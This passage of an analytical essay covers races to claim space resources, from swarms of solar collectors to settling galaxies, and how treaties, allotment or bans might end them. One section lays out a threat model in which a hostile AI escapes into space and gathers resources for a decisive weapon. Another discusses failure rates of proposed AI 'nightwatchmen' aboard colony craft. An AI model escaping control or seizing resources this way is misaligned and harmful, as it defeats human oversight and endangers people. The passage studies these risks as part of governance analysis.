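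Dai solved only this symmetrical case. A locust burns everything, so *b* is 0.5, and the same condition gives *a* = √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.207. That is the 41% of stock mentioned earlier, and this leaves the locust with 71% of the new galaxy.

Both results assume that burning twice as much as a rival wins twice as much territory. More generally, shares could be proportional to the amount burned raised to a power *s*. Dai's game has *s* = 1, and with a smaller *s*, extra burning wins less territory.

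| *s* | Two savers: each burns | Saver facing a locust: saver burns | Saver facing a locust: locust wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of its stock | 41% of its stock | 71% of the new galaxy |
| 0.5 | 25% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 51% |

Reducing *s* from 1 to 0.5 halves the waste from races between savers but barely reduces the locust's advantage. Agents with no interest in saving could therefore still have an advantage in a world where races waste little. That advantage nearly disappears only when extra effort achieves almost nothing.

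Greenblatt's view fits a different rule, in which effort stops helping beyond some point. Suppose each side can reach top speed by burning 1% of its stock, and a slower side loses everything. Both then burn at least 1% and split the new galaxy evenly. A locust that also burns the other 99% gains no extra territory.

Sandberg describes a case in which Dai's formula would make sense even when both sides travel at top speed. If luck decides which craft reaches a site first, a side that sends *a* probes against *b* equally good ones has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of winning each site, which is Dai's formula. This supports Dai's suggestion that racers would send more ships once they could not go faster.

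### How much is there to burn?

Even if Dai's formula is right, the total waste depends on how much the racers own before the race. Two savers together burn half the value of the prize if they own that much, which is again rent dissipation, though only partial. If the prize is much larger than their holdings, they burn everything they own. Two groups that burned an entire solar system to claim 4 billion galaxies would have wasted very little compared with the prize.

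A single direct launch wastes almost nothing, but the waste becomes serious when the race has many rounds. Dai asked whether craft could cross the universe directly, or whether colonies along the way would keep racing for new targets nearby. Suppose two savers treat each round as if it were the last. If each round doubles the territory they have claimed, they eventually burn about half of all the resources they reach. If each round doubles the *radius* of their territory, the volume grows eightfold, and they lose only an eighth, because they burn everything they held before the last round but keep what they gain in it.

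Another participant had spent time on the question during the previous year and now put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources at about 30%, lower than their earlier estimate. They thought settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, though travel between galaxies might take more. They still considered extreme waste plausible and saw no strong argument either way.

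The calculation with repeated rounds also assumes that colonies can burn whole galaxies before the next launch, which they could not do with starlight alone. Ord notes that stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight over their entire lives. Racers who could use only starlight would leave more than 99.9% of the stars' mass unused, however hard they competed. Dropping matter into a black hole turns about 5.7% of the matter's mass into light. Dai suggested that small black holes, which gradually evaporate into radiation, might convert matter into energy directly and much faster. If that works, colonies could burn a large part of a galaxy while there was still territory to win. Otherwise, most of the fuel might remain when the race ends.

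## Outgrowing rivals in the solar system without attacking them

People will have to divide the Sun's energy before anyone can race for other galaxies. Nearly all of the Sun's light escapes into space unused, and a country or company that could build solar collectors from asteroids could claim that light without taking anything from anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, and lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that would follow.

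In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. The essay is openly speculative and leaves aside whether rivals would respond with force. Davidson gives one argument based on growth on Earth and another based on unclaimed resources.

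### Growth that feeds on itself

Economies today grow roughly exponentially. If one is eight times as large as another and both double every 30 years, it stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

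In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output *Y* grows at the rate *kY*, and starts at *Y*₀, then after time *t* it is

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kY*₀), so the formula must fail before then, as growth runs into physical limits. That time comes sooner for a larger economy. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40. When 90% of the leader's time to infinite output has passed, its output has grown tenfold to 600, while the other's has grown to only 100, making their shares 86% and 14%. At 96%, the outputs are 1,500 and 111, and the shares are 93% and 7%.

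In the earlier example, the gap between the two settlers grew because one doubled faster from the start. These two economies follow the same growth rule, and the leader grows faster only because it is bigger. Davidson also describes the effect as a lead in time. An economy that is 50% larger than its rival, with both growing at 3% a year, is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

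### Trade and copying

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, which makes it harder for one to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be about 72%. Davidson's figures for the United States and its main allies already add up to 50.5% of world output.

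The size of the initial majority matters, though. By the formula above, an economy that starts with 60% reaches 90% when its output has grown 16-fold. A bloc that starts with 50.5% needs its output to grow about 400-fold, and technology might reach its limits before then.

Cutting off trade would also hurt, since no country makes everything it needs. Different countries carry out different steps in making computer chips, and a country working alone would have to rediscover many of them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and if output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might not need to break off trade, because it could use the threat to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

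Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. AI companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots there. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

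One commenter thought Davidson overestimated how much copying would help others catch up. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of normal progress, and a machine would be obsolete by the time people reverse-engineering it at ordinary human speed understood it. Davidson replied that the others would have AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. The commenter agreed that this would make a difference but doubted that the others would have comparable AI soon enough.

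A company might avoid some of these problems because it can coordinate more easily than a country and would have less trouble refusing sales that helped its rivals. Davidson considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. If its capital doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

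Another critic objected that outgrowing a rival is not the same as dominating it. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Defense dominance provides this kind of security, in which a small country keeps its territory and independence while its share of the world shrinks. Davidson answered that a large enough economic lead would probably bring technology that could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Defense would then no longer be dominant, and the leader could win by force.

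### Making a temporary lead permanent

A lead based only on technology may not last, because the others can catch up once the leader has invented everything useful. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after its rivals caught up in technology. Davidson argues that a country with 90% of world output would make its temporary lead permanent if it took 90% of the solar system's resources. This argument depends on whether the leader can hold what it claims.

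Davidson leaves open whether the race would also *increase* the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others foresaw the danger and claimed their part. Or being first might bring such large advantages that the country claimed more than 90%. Which happens depends on how a small head start grows, which another researcher has tried to model.

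### Collectors that build collectors

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London who works on space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, the competition moves to the Sun's energy. If nobody wins that, it moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of what happens in the long term and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could send ships to other stars sooner than anyone else, and could probably stop rivals from leaving the solar system.

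The goal in the second stage is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Stone writes that even a thousandth of a full swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but this figure is wrong however we read it. The Sun puts out 3.85 × 10^26 watts, according to *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm as a form of Dyson sphere*. A thousandth of that is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. It is also about 21 billion times the power that people used in 2019, which Project Dyson (2026) reports as 18.35 trillion watts. If the collectors turned a third of the light into electricity, they would still supply 7 billion times as much power as people used. Stone's conclusion still holds, because a tiny part of a swarm would supply far more power than all the economies on Earth use.

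Stone's model adapts Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan, in which each new collector powers further mining, but mines asteroids instead. Growth starts slowly, and most of it comes near the end. In the Mercury plan, the machines dig up 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. One commenter thought it could be much quicker, because a billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month would match Mercury's mass in about four years, if it could get rid of its heat.

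In Stone's model, the first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first builder started with $500 million of equipment, a rival who noticed four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up, and one who waited another year would need $75 billion. A large country could afford either sum, but Stone doubts that it could build and launch so much equipment in time. A latecomer with better machines might still catch up. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. A rival who started four years late but doubled every six months would overtake the leader after about 15 more years, if unclaimed resources remained.

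We can use these numbers to explore Davidson's open question. Suppose two countries produce 60% and 40% of world output, each invests the same fraction of its own output in collectors, and their swarms grow at the same steady rate until the resources run out. The table shows how much the larger country ends up with.

| When the larger country starts | Its final share if swarms double every 7.5 months | Its final share if they double every month |
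|---|---|---|
| A year late | 33% | Less than 0.1% |
| Three months late | 53% | 16% |
| At the same time | 60% | 60% |
| Three months early | 66% | 92% |
| A year early | 82% | More than 99.9% |

If both countries start at the same time, their shares stay the same. To turn 60% into 90%, the larger country needs a head start of about 2.6 doublings, which is 20 months at the slower rate and less than three months at the faster one. With the same 20-month head start at the slower rate, the smaller country would end up with 80%.

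### Taking the light without touching the collector

These calculations assume that builders keep what they claim, but Stone points out that a rival can build closer to the Sun and shade their collectors. Sunlight is 100 times as intense at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, so a swarm there could catch the same light with a hundredth of the area. A latecomer with far less material could therefore undo the first builder's lead.

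Each builder then has a reason to move inward until heat stops them. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark panel facing the Sun and giving off heat from both sides would reach about 770°C, hot enough to melt aluminum. Stone thinks the swarm with the best design might win, which would make it less likely that several owners share the Sun. None of this matters while the swarms are small, because a swarm that covers a thousandth of the sky around the Sun blocks only a thousandth of the light.

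Shading makes it harder to distinguish claiming unowned resources from displacing a rival. The inner builder occupies an empty orbit and attacks nobody, but takes energy that someone else was already using. Defense dominance would protect the outer collectors from missiles but not from shading. Whether the inner builder has taken another's property depends on whether the first builder owned the light or only the orbit, much as the fox case depended on what a hunter had to do to own the fox. The answer would also matter to people on Earth. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) notes that a structure enclosing the Sun would reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make it much harder for other life here to survive.

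### Why rivals might not wait

A commenter on Stone's account doubted that anyone would get a long head start. Machines that could build an industry in space could also build one on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be racing to grow. Nobody would choose to wait a year, because a one-year gap would be decisive.

Stone replied that a weaker country might still get ahead by turning to space while stronger ones concentrated on Earth. It might already own mines and factories in space, or make an investment that others thought reckless. It might even build in secret, disguising its collectors as part of an asteroid mine or keeping them on the far side of the Sun. But Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Another commenter compared today's space companies to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly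 would take a program larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

Davidson raised a different doubt, that growth on Earth might settle the matter before anyone built much in space. The formula for self-feeding growth suggests that this could happen within Earth's energy limits. An economy that starts with 60% of world output reaches 99% when its output has grown about 200-fold. If energy use grew in step with output, the world would then be using a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if rivals on Earth stay close behind by copying, as Davidson thinks they may, the race in space matters more.

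Whoever controls access to space could also keep others out. In a podcast episode from November 2026, Forethought's Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. They consider whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to do this but not to use it. A country that shot down its rivals' rockets to keep them out of space would be expanding through aggression.

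Rivals may respond before they have been outgrown. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a Russian and Chinese partnership to develop weapons against Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites. One Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. SpaceX put its satellites in empty orbits, but these rivals still treat the network as a threat. If satellites are that easy to destroy, defense does not have the advantage near Earth, and the first claimant might not keep its lead.

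### Defenders who never leave Earth

AI systems built to protect people might be among the slowest to expand. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that this would be dangerous if four conditions held: several powerful AI systems exist, the protective ones obey people who do not settle space, a hostile one escapes into space, and it can gather enough resources there to build a decisive weapon. That weapon might be a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or an asteroid steered toward us. The essay concludes that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest. It applies the same rule to scientific discoveries not yet made.

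If an attacker needs *D* times as many resources as the defender to win, the defender is safe as long as it holds at least 1/(1 + *D*) of the total. Stone guesses that *D* is about 5 for a war between two star systems that both have swarms, so a defender would need a sixth of their combined resources. But Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A defender that relied on that light alone, against a rival with all the rest, would need *D* to be more than 2 billion, which is too large a defensive advantage to be plausible.

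A commenter replied that anything large and thin in space would be easy to wreck. Defenders on Earth could fire a cheap projectile at a giant laser before it was ready, so they would probably win until the rival had become far more powerful. The essay's author largely agreed but thought the same danger would arise if the hostile AI built up its strength farther away. Defenders therefore need to watch distant space and be willing to act there, even if they do not want to settle it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* finds the general balance between protective and hostile AI uncertain, so defenders could not count on an advantage that let them ignore the rest of the solar system.

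### Early starts and scruples

The growth formula and the table of head starts don't include an agent's character. A country can lead because it had the largest economy or the best rockets when the race began. It can then win nearly everything even if premise 5 of the objection, that what makes an agent fast conflicts with having scruples, is false.

Scruples matter more when the leader has to hold technology back. Davidson thinks many Americans would dislike excluding other democracies from trade and making everyone poorer so that their own country could dominate. A small group that had seized power in a coup would have fewer such doubts, and could order its AI systems to block the sales. In a January 2026 podcast episode, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a rapid industrial expansion. But in Davidson's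 account, technology spreads mostly because companies want to make a profit, not because of scruples. Davidson also thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. In that case, the countries that outgrew the rest would be ones trying to keep power away from dictators.

Delay is a more direct handicap. A country could decide how to use the Sun's energy after claiming it, but if it wanted to consult the rest of the world first, the claim would have to wait. In the table, a country that starts with 60% of world output and spends a year consulting while its rival builds ends up with 33% at the slower growth rate and almost nothing at the faster one. The defensive AI systems are in a similar position if they stay on Earth because the law gives them no authority to leave. Legislators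 could change the law, but they would have to do so before a rival got too far ahead.

Stone describes how one or two companies could gain control of most of the Sun's energy without meaning any harm, just by starting early and continuing to reinvest. They come to dominate asteroid mining, legally and for profit. They build solar panels to power their mines, then use the mines to build more panels, and by the time anyone else tries to do the same, they are five years ahead. By Stone's figures, a rival that started five years later with the same amount of equipment would have less than 1% of the collectors.

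## Ending the race by agreement, allotment or prohibition

In Stone's story, one or two companies take most of the Sun's energy without breaking any law. Governments could try to prevent this, and the larger races that might follow, in three ways. Rivals could agree to slow down. An authority could allot unclaimed resources before anyone set out, so that nobody would gain by arriving first. Or governments could forbid certain kinds of expansion. Existing law contains elements of all three, though nobody designed it for a race on this scale.

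### Claims on the Moon

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. In August 2025, Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, nevertheless said of the best part of the Moon, which has both ice and sunlight: "We want to get there first and claim that for America." NASA planned to put a nuclear reactor near the Moon's south pole by 2030. Nelson and Schuman argue in *Return to the Moon*, a 2026 article for the Harvard International Law Journal, that a country could get much of what Duffy wanted without making a formal claim.

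Under other articles of the treaty, a country keeps control of the equipment it lands, may build stations and may require advance notice from visitors. Other countries must consult it before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with its work. Nobody else can use a reactor's site while it stands there. Nelson and Schuman think it is an open question how long a reactor could occupy a site before this became appropriation. The Apollo landers have occupied their sites for more than fifty years.

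According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023), existing agreements do not settle whether private operators can claim territory or own what they extract, and they provide few ways to resolve disputes. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes how some countries have passed their own laws. A 2015 US statute gives American citizens and companies property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws. The US statute covers what a company has extracted, not the ground it came from. This gives miners a reason to dig quickly, much like the bison hunters, who could own a dead animal but not the herd.

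The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States drew up for lunar exploration, support the same reading of the treaty. More than 40 countries have signed them, agreeing that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Accords also provide for *safety zones* around operations, within which countries notify one another and coordinate to avoid interference. The zones are supposed to respect everyone's right of access and to be temporary, though a mine that ran for a century could keep its zone that whole time. According to a comment on *Space governance problem profile*, the zones could allow something like an exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls the fish and oil.

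China and Russia have not signed, and are planning a lunar program with its own rules. A Stimson Center commentary objects that "it doesn't work if only your friends stop at red lights". The 1979 Moon Agreement, an earlier attempt at stricter common rules, failed because the major space powers stayed out. The competition has since become more urgent. In *Today's space race could turn fatal*, Steer (2026) considers that year's Artemis II flight around the Moon important mainly for geopolitical reasons, and calls for new rules.

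Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) defends the treaty as protection for one of humanity's few remaining commons and says corporate lobbying is eroding it. Keeping space a commons would prevent anyone from owning a crater or a star, but it would not end the race unless someone also limited how much each user could take.

### A queue for orbits

Satellite operators already work under a first-come rule. Governments file their operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and orbits. Anyone who files later for the same frequencies and orbits has to coordinate with the earlier filer, even if the earlier filer has launched nothing. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, June 2026) reports that China filed for well over 100 times as many satellites as it is thought to have in orbit.

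This rule favors early claimants even more than Judge Livingston's rule for foxes, since a filer does not need a reasonable prospect of launching anything. To discourage "paper satellites", the ITU requires an operator to launch 10% of its satellites within nine years, half within 12 and all within 14. China would therefore need 24,400 in orbit by 2035, at least 12 times as many as it has now. Like the residence requirement for homesteaders, the deadlines remove idle claims, but they do so by favoring whoever can launch fastest.

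The United States is also approving very large satellite constellations. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centers, in orbits 500 to 1,002 kilometers up (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The first are due by 2033 (Aviation Week 2026, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*). In July, SpaceX had also asked to launch 100,000 communications satellites (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). By comparison, a little over 10,000 satellites of all kinds were working in low orbit in mid-2025.

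A million satellites take up room in orbit even though an FCC license does not make SpaceX the owner of that orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns about collisions, the effects of burning satellites on the atmosphere, and interference with astronomy. If SpaceX does not pay for such harm to others, it has the same kind of advantage as the reckless claimant in the land race.

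### Agreement between rivals who lose by racing

The three remedies suit different rivals and need different kinds of enforcement.

| Remedy | Rivals it works on | What someone has to detect | What enforcement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Those who would all prefer a slower race | Secret building or launches | A credible threat to start racing again |
| Allotment | Those who will accept a fixed share, or whom others can stop at launch | Craft heading for other people's sites | Control of launches, or a guard on every craft |
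| Prohibition | Those who refuse every deal | Forbidden expanders, while they are still weak | Lasting power over anyone who might become one |

Agreement works best among agents who want to keep resources. Carlsmith is optimistic that they can avoid many wasteful races, partly because better technology may make promises easier to keep. But each agent still has a reason to cheat if it can gain a lead before anyone notices.

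How quickly others must notice cheating depends on how fast the cheater grows. Suppose two equally strong countries agree not to build solar collectors in space. One starts secretly, and the other starts as soon as it finds out. If their collectors double every seven and a half months, a cheater with a three-month lead ends up with 57% of the Sun's energy, and one with a year's lead gets 75%. If the collectors double every month, a three-month lead gets the cheater 89%. To hold the cheater to 57% in that case, its rival would have to notice within 12 days.

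MacAskill is fairly hopeful about such agreements between the United States and China. *How to make the future better* argues that spying would probably expose any sudden acceleration, so each country could keep responding to the other's behavior. One could limit how many power stations it built each year and keep to that limit only if the other did the same. The gains would also be so large that a government should prefer a guaranteed 80% of them to an 80% chance of all of them. That argument is weaker for an expander that values each extra galaxy as much as the last, because it would be indifferent between the two options.

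Threats to resume racing are much less effective between stars. If a rival 10 light-years away breaks an agreement and launches, the news takes 10 years to arrive. By the earlier formula for late starts, a civilization that launches as soon as it sees the rival's launch gets a share of distant territory equal to (1 − *v*)/2, where *v* is the speed of both sides' craft as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is 25% at half the speed of light and 5% at 90%. It doesn't depend on the distance between the two sides, because a rival farther away takes longer to arrive but also gives later warning. An agreement about the stars is therefore much easier to enforce while everyone who could break it still lives in one solar system.

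Other contracts have the same problem. Forethought imagines someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda who each promise to run the kind of minds the other values. If one cheats, the other keeps its promise for about two million years before finding out. A more promising approach is to build the agreement into the parties' machines. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought describes treaties in which both countries make all their military and police AI systems loyal to the terms. Each country would need to inspect the other's systems closely enough to be sure of their goals, and to know that it had found every system.

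### Dividing the stars before anyone leaves

Allotment removes the reward for speed. If a star already has an owner and everyone respects that, the owner can wait for the best time to settle it. Owners no longer have to use up resources to arrive first, and slow settlers lose nothing to fast ones.

Countries might find it easier to settle present disagreements over distant stars than over nearby ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries care little about gains in the far future, so they might make generous offers about those gains to show goodwill. But it is not sure that countries actually do this.

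The harder question is who should get what. An auction favors the rich, and dividing everything equally raises the question of who counts. MacAskill asks about future generations, digital people, and people who don't want to own a distant star. Some star systems might remain nature reserves or belong to everyone collectively. Any rule that gives each person a share rewards people for creating more claimants. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* expected people to copy themselves to get more shares. The essay's author replied that the rules could count all the copies as one person, though someone would then have to decide how different a copy must become before it counts separately.

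A lottery favors neither speed nor wealth, but it can leave some people with nothing. If an authority raffled off 100 billion stars one at a time among 10 billion people, each person would receive 10 on average, but about 450,000 would receive none. Giving everyone the same number of stars would avoid this, though stars differ so much that the shares might not be equally valuable.

*Contra AI 2040* criticizes a scenario in which people receive claims to space and can sell them. Rich people buy up other people's galaxies, so the wealth people hold when AI transforms the economy becomes permanent. The critic compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies, often sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners. The critic would forbid people to sell their shares of space or lease them for very long periods.

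Such a division can end the race for stars, but announcing it could start an earlier race for whatever its rules reward. For example, if people expect their wealth on a certain date to determine their share of the universe, they have a reason to take reckless risks before that date and to oppose safety rules that might delay their profits.

The critic also suggests dividing space in stages. An authority could allot everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, for a later decision. It could then learn from mistakes in earlier rounds. But the decision about a shell has to reach it before the settlers do. If craft advance at 0.826 times the speed of light, as in Hanson's example, people on Earth have about 210 years to decide who gets the next shell and about 420 for the one after that. At 99% of the speed of light, each extra shell gives them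 only about 10 more years. They could take longer only if settlers were willing, or compelled, to wait at the boundary.

### Catching settlers who leave early

In 1998, Wei Dai questioned Hanson's assumption that nobody could enforce rights to empty sites when seeds move so fast. Dai thought other colonists in the area could enforce those rights. Hanson replied that catching "sooners", settlers who entered Oklahoma before the official start, would take exponentially more resources the farther ahead they got.

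The earlier example shows why. Seeds stop every 1,000 light-years for a century of growth, and a colony has to launch about 22,000 for one to complete the next hop. Enforcers could gain 100 years on a sooner by skipping a stop, but they would have to launch nearly 500 million seeds for one to survive the 2,000 light-year flight. Gaining 200 years would take more than 10 trillion. The one enforcer that arrived would still face a colony that had prepared to defend itself.

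Dai also suggested that colonists could shun the descendants of anyone who broke the rules and attack them on sight. Hanson pointed out that colonists would then have to suspect any craft that could not prove where it came from, and that sooners far ahead of everyone else might not care. Secure defense weakens this punishment further because the outcasts can hold their sites against attack.

Dai's last suggestion was that colonists with a common origin might respect one another's rights, so that violations occurred only along the borders between such groups. Hanson thought that even then, each group would keep moving at full speed for fear of falling behind its neighbors.

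Forethought proposes putting an AI "nightwatchman" on every craft, so that nobody has to chase settlers who break the rules. The nightwatchman would travel with the settlers and remain more powerful than anyone else in their colony. It would enforce limits on racing and stop settlers from taking other people's sites. No craft could leave the colony without a copy on board. Governments would only have to inspect craft before the first launches, while everyone was still in one solar system.

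This would answer Hanson's doubt if the inspections missed nobody. Otherwise the limits on racing would slow the law-abiding colonies and leave the front to whoever had escaped inspection. The nightwatchmen might also fail. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan reaches about 4 billion galaxies. If each galaxy had 100 billion settled stars, and each star's nightwatchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about 400 million would fail.

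Not all of these failures would restart the race. Once every nearby site has an owner who can defend it, a rogue colony has little left to claim. So to prevent a race, the nightwatchmen need to be reliable mainly during settlement. They would have to work for much longer to prevent the other disasters Forethought has in mind, such as vacuum decay or enormous suffering.

Forethought accepts that the proposal has serious drawbacks. Identical nightwatchmen might share a flaw, while using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The nightwatchmen would have to watch every large industrial site, and a bad set of rules could last indefinitely. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a few narrow rules.

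### Forbidding some expanders

Some rivals, such as locusts that value burning resources for its own sake, would reject both an agreement and an allotted share. Carlsmith thinks the usual answer to such rivals is to stop them from arising, or at least from growing strong enough to compete. This might mean banning the creation of minds with locust-like values, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technology or military power.

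Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that must prevent dangerous competitors from arising has an excuse to crush anyone who might become one. People who favor more control tend to imagine their preferred version, but may get a tyranny or an incompetent monopoly that blocks newcomers. Carlsmith also worries that a society could lock itself down so completely that it stopped exploring, learning and correcting its mistakes.

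An attempt to end the race might fail anyway. The authorities would have to foresee new threats, survive their own internal conflicts and keep their values from drifting. Competition also occurs at many levels, among firms and ideas as well as governments, and nobody could shut down all of it. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least when it comes from locust-like agents.

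The dangers of a ban depend on what it covers. Officials can enforce a ban on unauthorized launches by watching launch sites. Enforcing a ban on locust-like *values* would require them to read minds and decide how much love of growth is too much. An ambitious company and a partial locust might look the same from outside. A ban on conduct is less intrusive and would also stop careless people with good values, but a locust that obeyed it could keep gathering power on Earth.

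Stone would forbid all travel between stars until someone had worked out how to govern the settlements. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Stone lists what a government would need to prevent disasters that could destroy a whole galaxy's civilization, and remarks that some of these requirements together basically describe God. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way to cause such a disaster, detect anyone who tried, and be able to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid.

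A few early violations might not ruin the plan, because the first starships will probably be slow. A craft traveling at 1% of the speed of light would take 420 years to reach a star 4.2 light-years away. Officials in craft traveling at half the speed of light could leave 400 years later and still arrive first. Stone thinks they could probably persuade the early settlers to accept common rules. This stops working once the violators' craft are nearly as fast as anyone else's.

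A ban does not bind civilizations that arose elsewhere. An audience member asked Carlsmith whether a civilization that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or end up in wasteful arms races with them, but guessed that life is so rare that there are no aliens within our reach.

### Delay and temporary claims

MacAskill wants to postpone large-scale settlement because we do not yet know how to divide space well. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain resources, or require international approval first. These limits could take effect only later, when AI begins to speed up its own development or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws and treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. MacAskill thinks advocates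 could add such a clause without much resistance, because few people expect it to matter soon.

In the forum post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill also suggests working toward a shared reading of the Outer Space Treaty that clearly outlaws grabbing resources just by getting there first. This would close the loophole that Nelson and Schuman describe, in which a country takes a site by using it.

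The 1% threshold could come too late. A space economy that doubled every seven and a half months would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to equal it in about four years, but one that doubled every month would take less than seven months. The threshold could also come too early. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that the private space industry will exceed $1 trillion by 2040, which is nearly 1% of today's world economy, and much of that would come from satellites serving people on Earth. A limit based on how much energy or material people use in space would be closer to what matters.

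The obvious objection to a delay is that only careful people will respect it. In the earlier calculations, a civilization that waits five years loses almost nothing if it is alone, but can lose half its share if a rival 10 light-years away keeps going. MacAskill sees a similar problem with rules to slow AI development, which would put responsible countries at a disadvantage if others ignored them. Delay is therefore safest when everyone who could launch accepts it and can check on the others. 80,000 Hours thinks this may require more international agreement than anyone can achieve, and suggests working out in advance how to allocate property. MacAskill also expects the world not to wait, and proposes preparing better rules for that case.

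A careful country could take a middle course between racing and doing nothing by building launchers and leaving them idle, so it can respond quickly if a rival breaks the agreement. Within the solar system, where news takes only hours to arrive, this might remove most of the advantage of cheating. But idle launchers look much like preparations to cheat, so rivals would need to inspect one another's launchers.

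MacAskill would also make early arrangements expire unless people renewed them, perhaps every 20 years. The precedent is Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members still needed one another when the interim agreements ended, while a settler who had held a star for 20 years might not need anyone else.

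### When an allocation goes wrong

Defense dominance makes it hard to correct mistakes because it protects bad owners as well as good ones. Suppose evicting a holder takes 100 times as many resources as the holder uses to defend itself. Anyone with more than about 1% of all resources could then hold out against everyone else combined. Smaller holders would be easier to defeat, but taking back one star might use up the resources of many other stars.

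On Earth, people can sometimes correct an unfair division of land through taxes, courts or reform, because owners depend on governments that can enforce such decisions. An owner several light-years away, with its own industry and defenses, does not depend on such a government. If it had been given a star on the condition that it return it after a century, it could refuse to do so.

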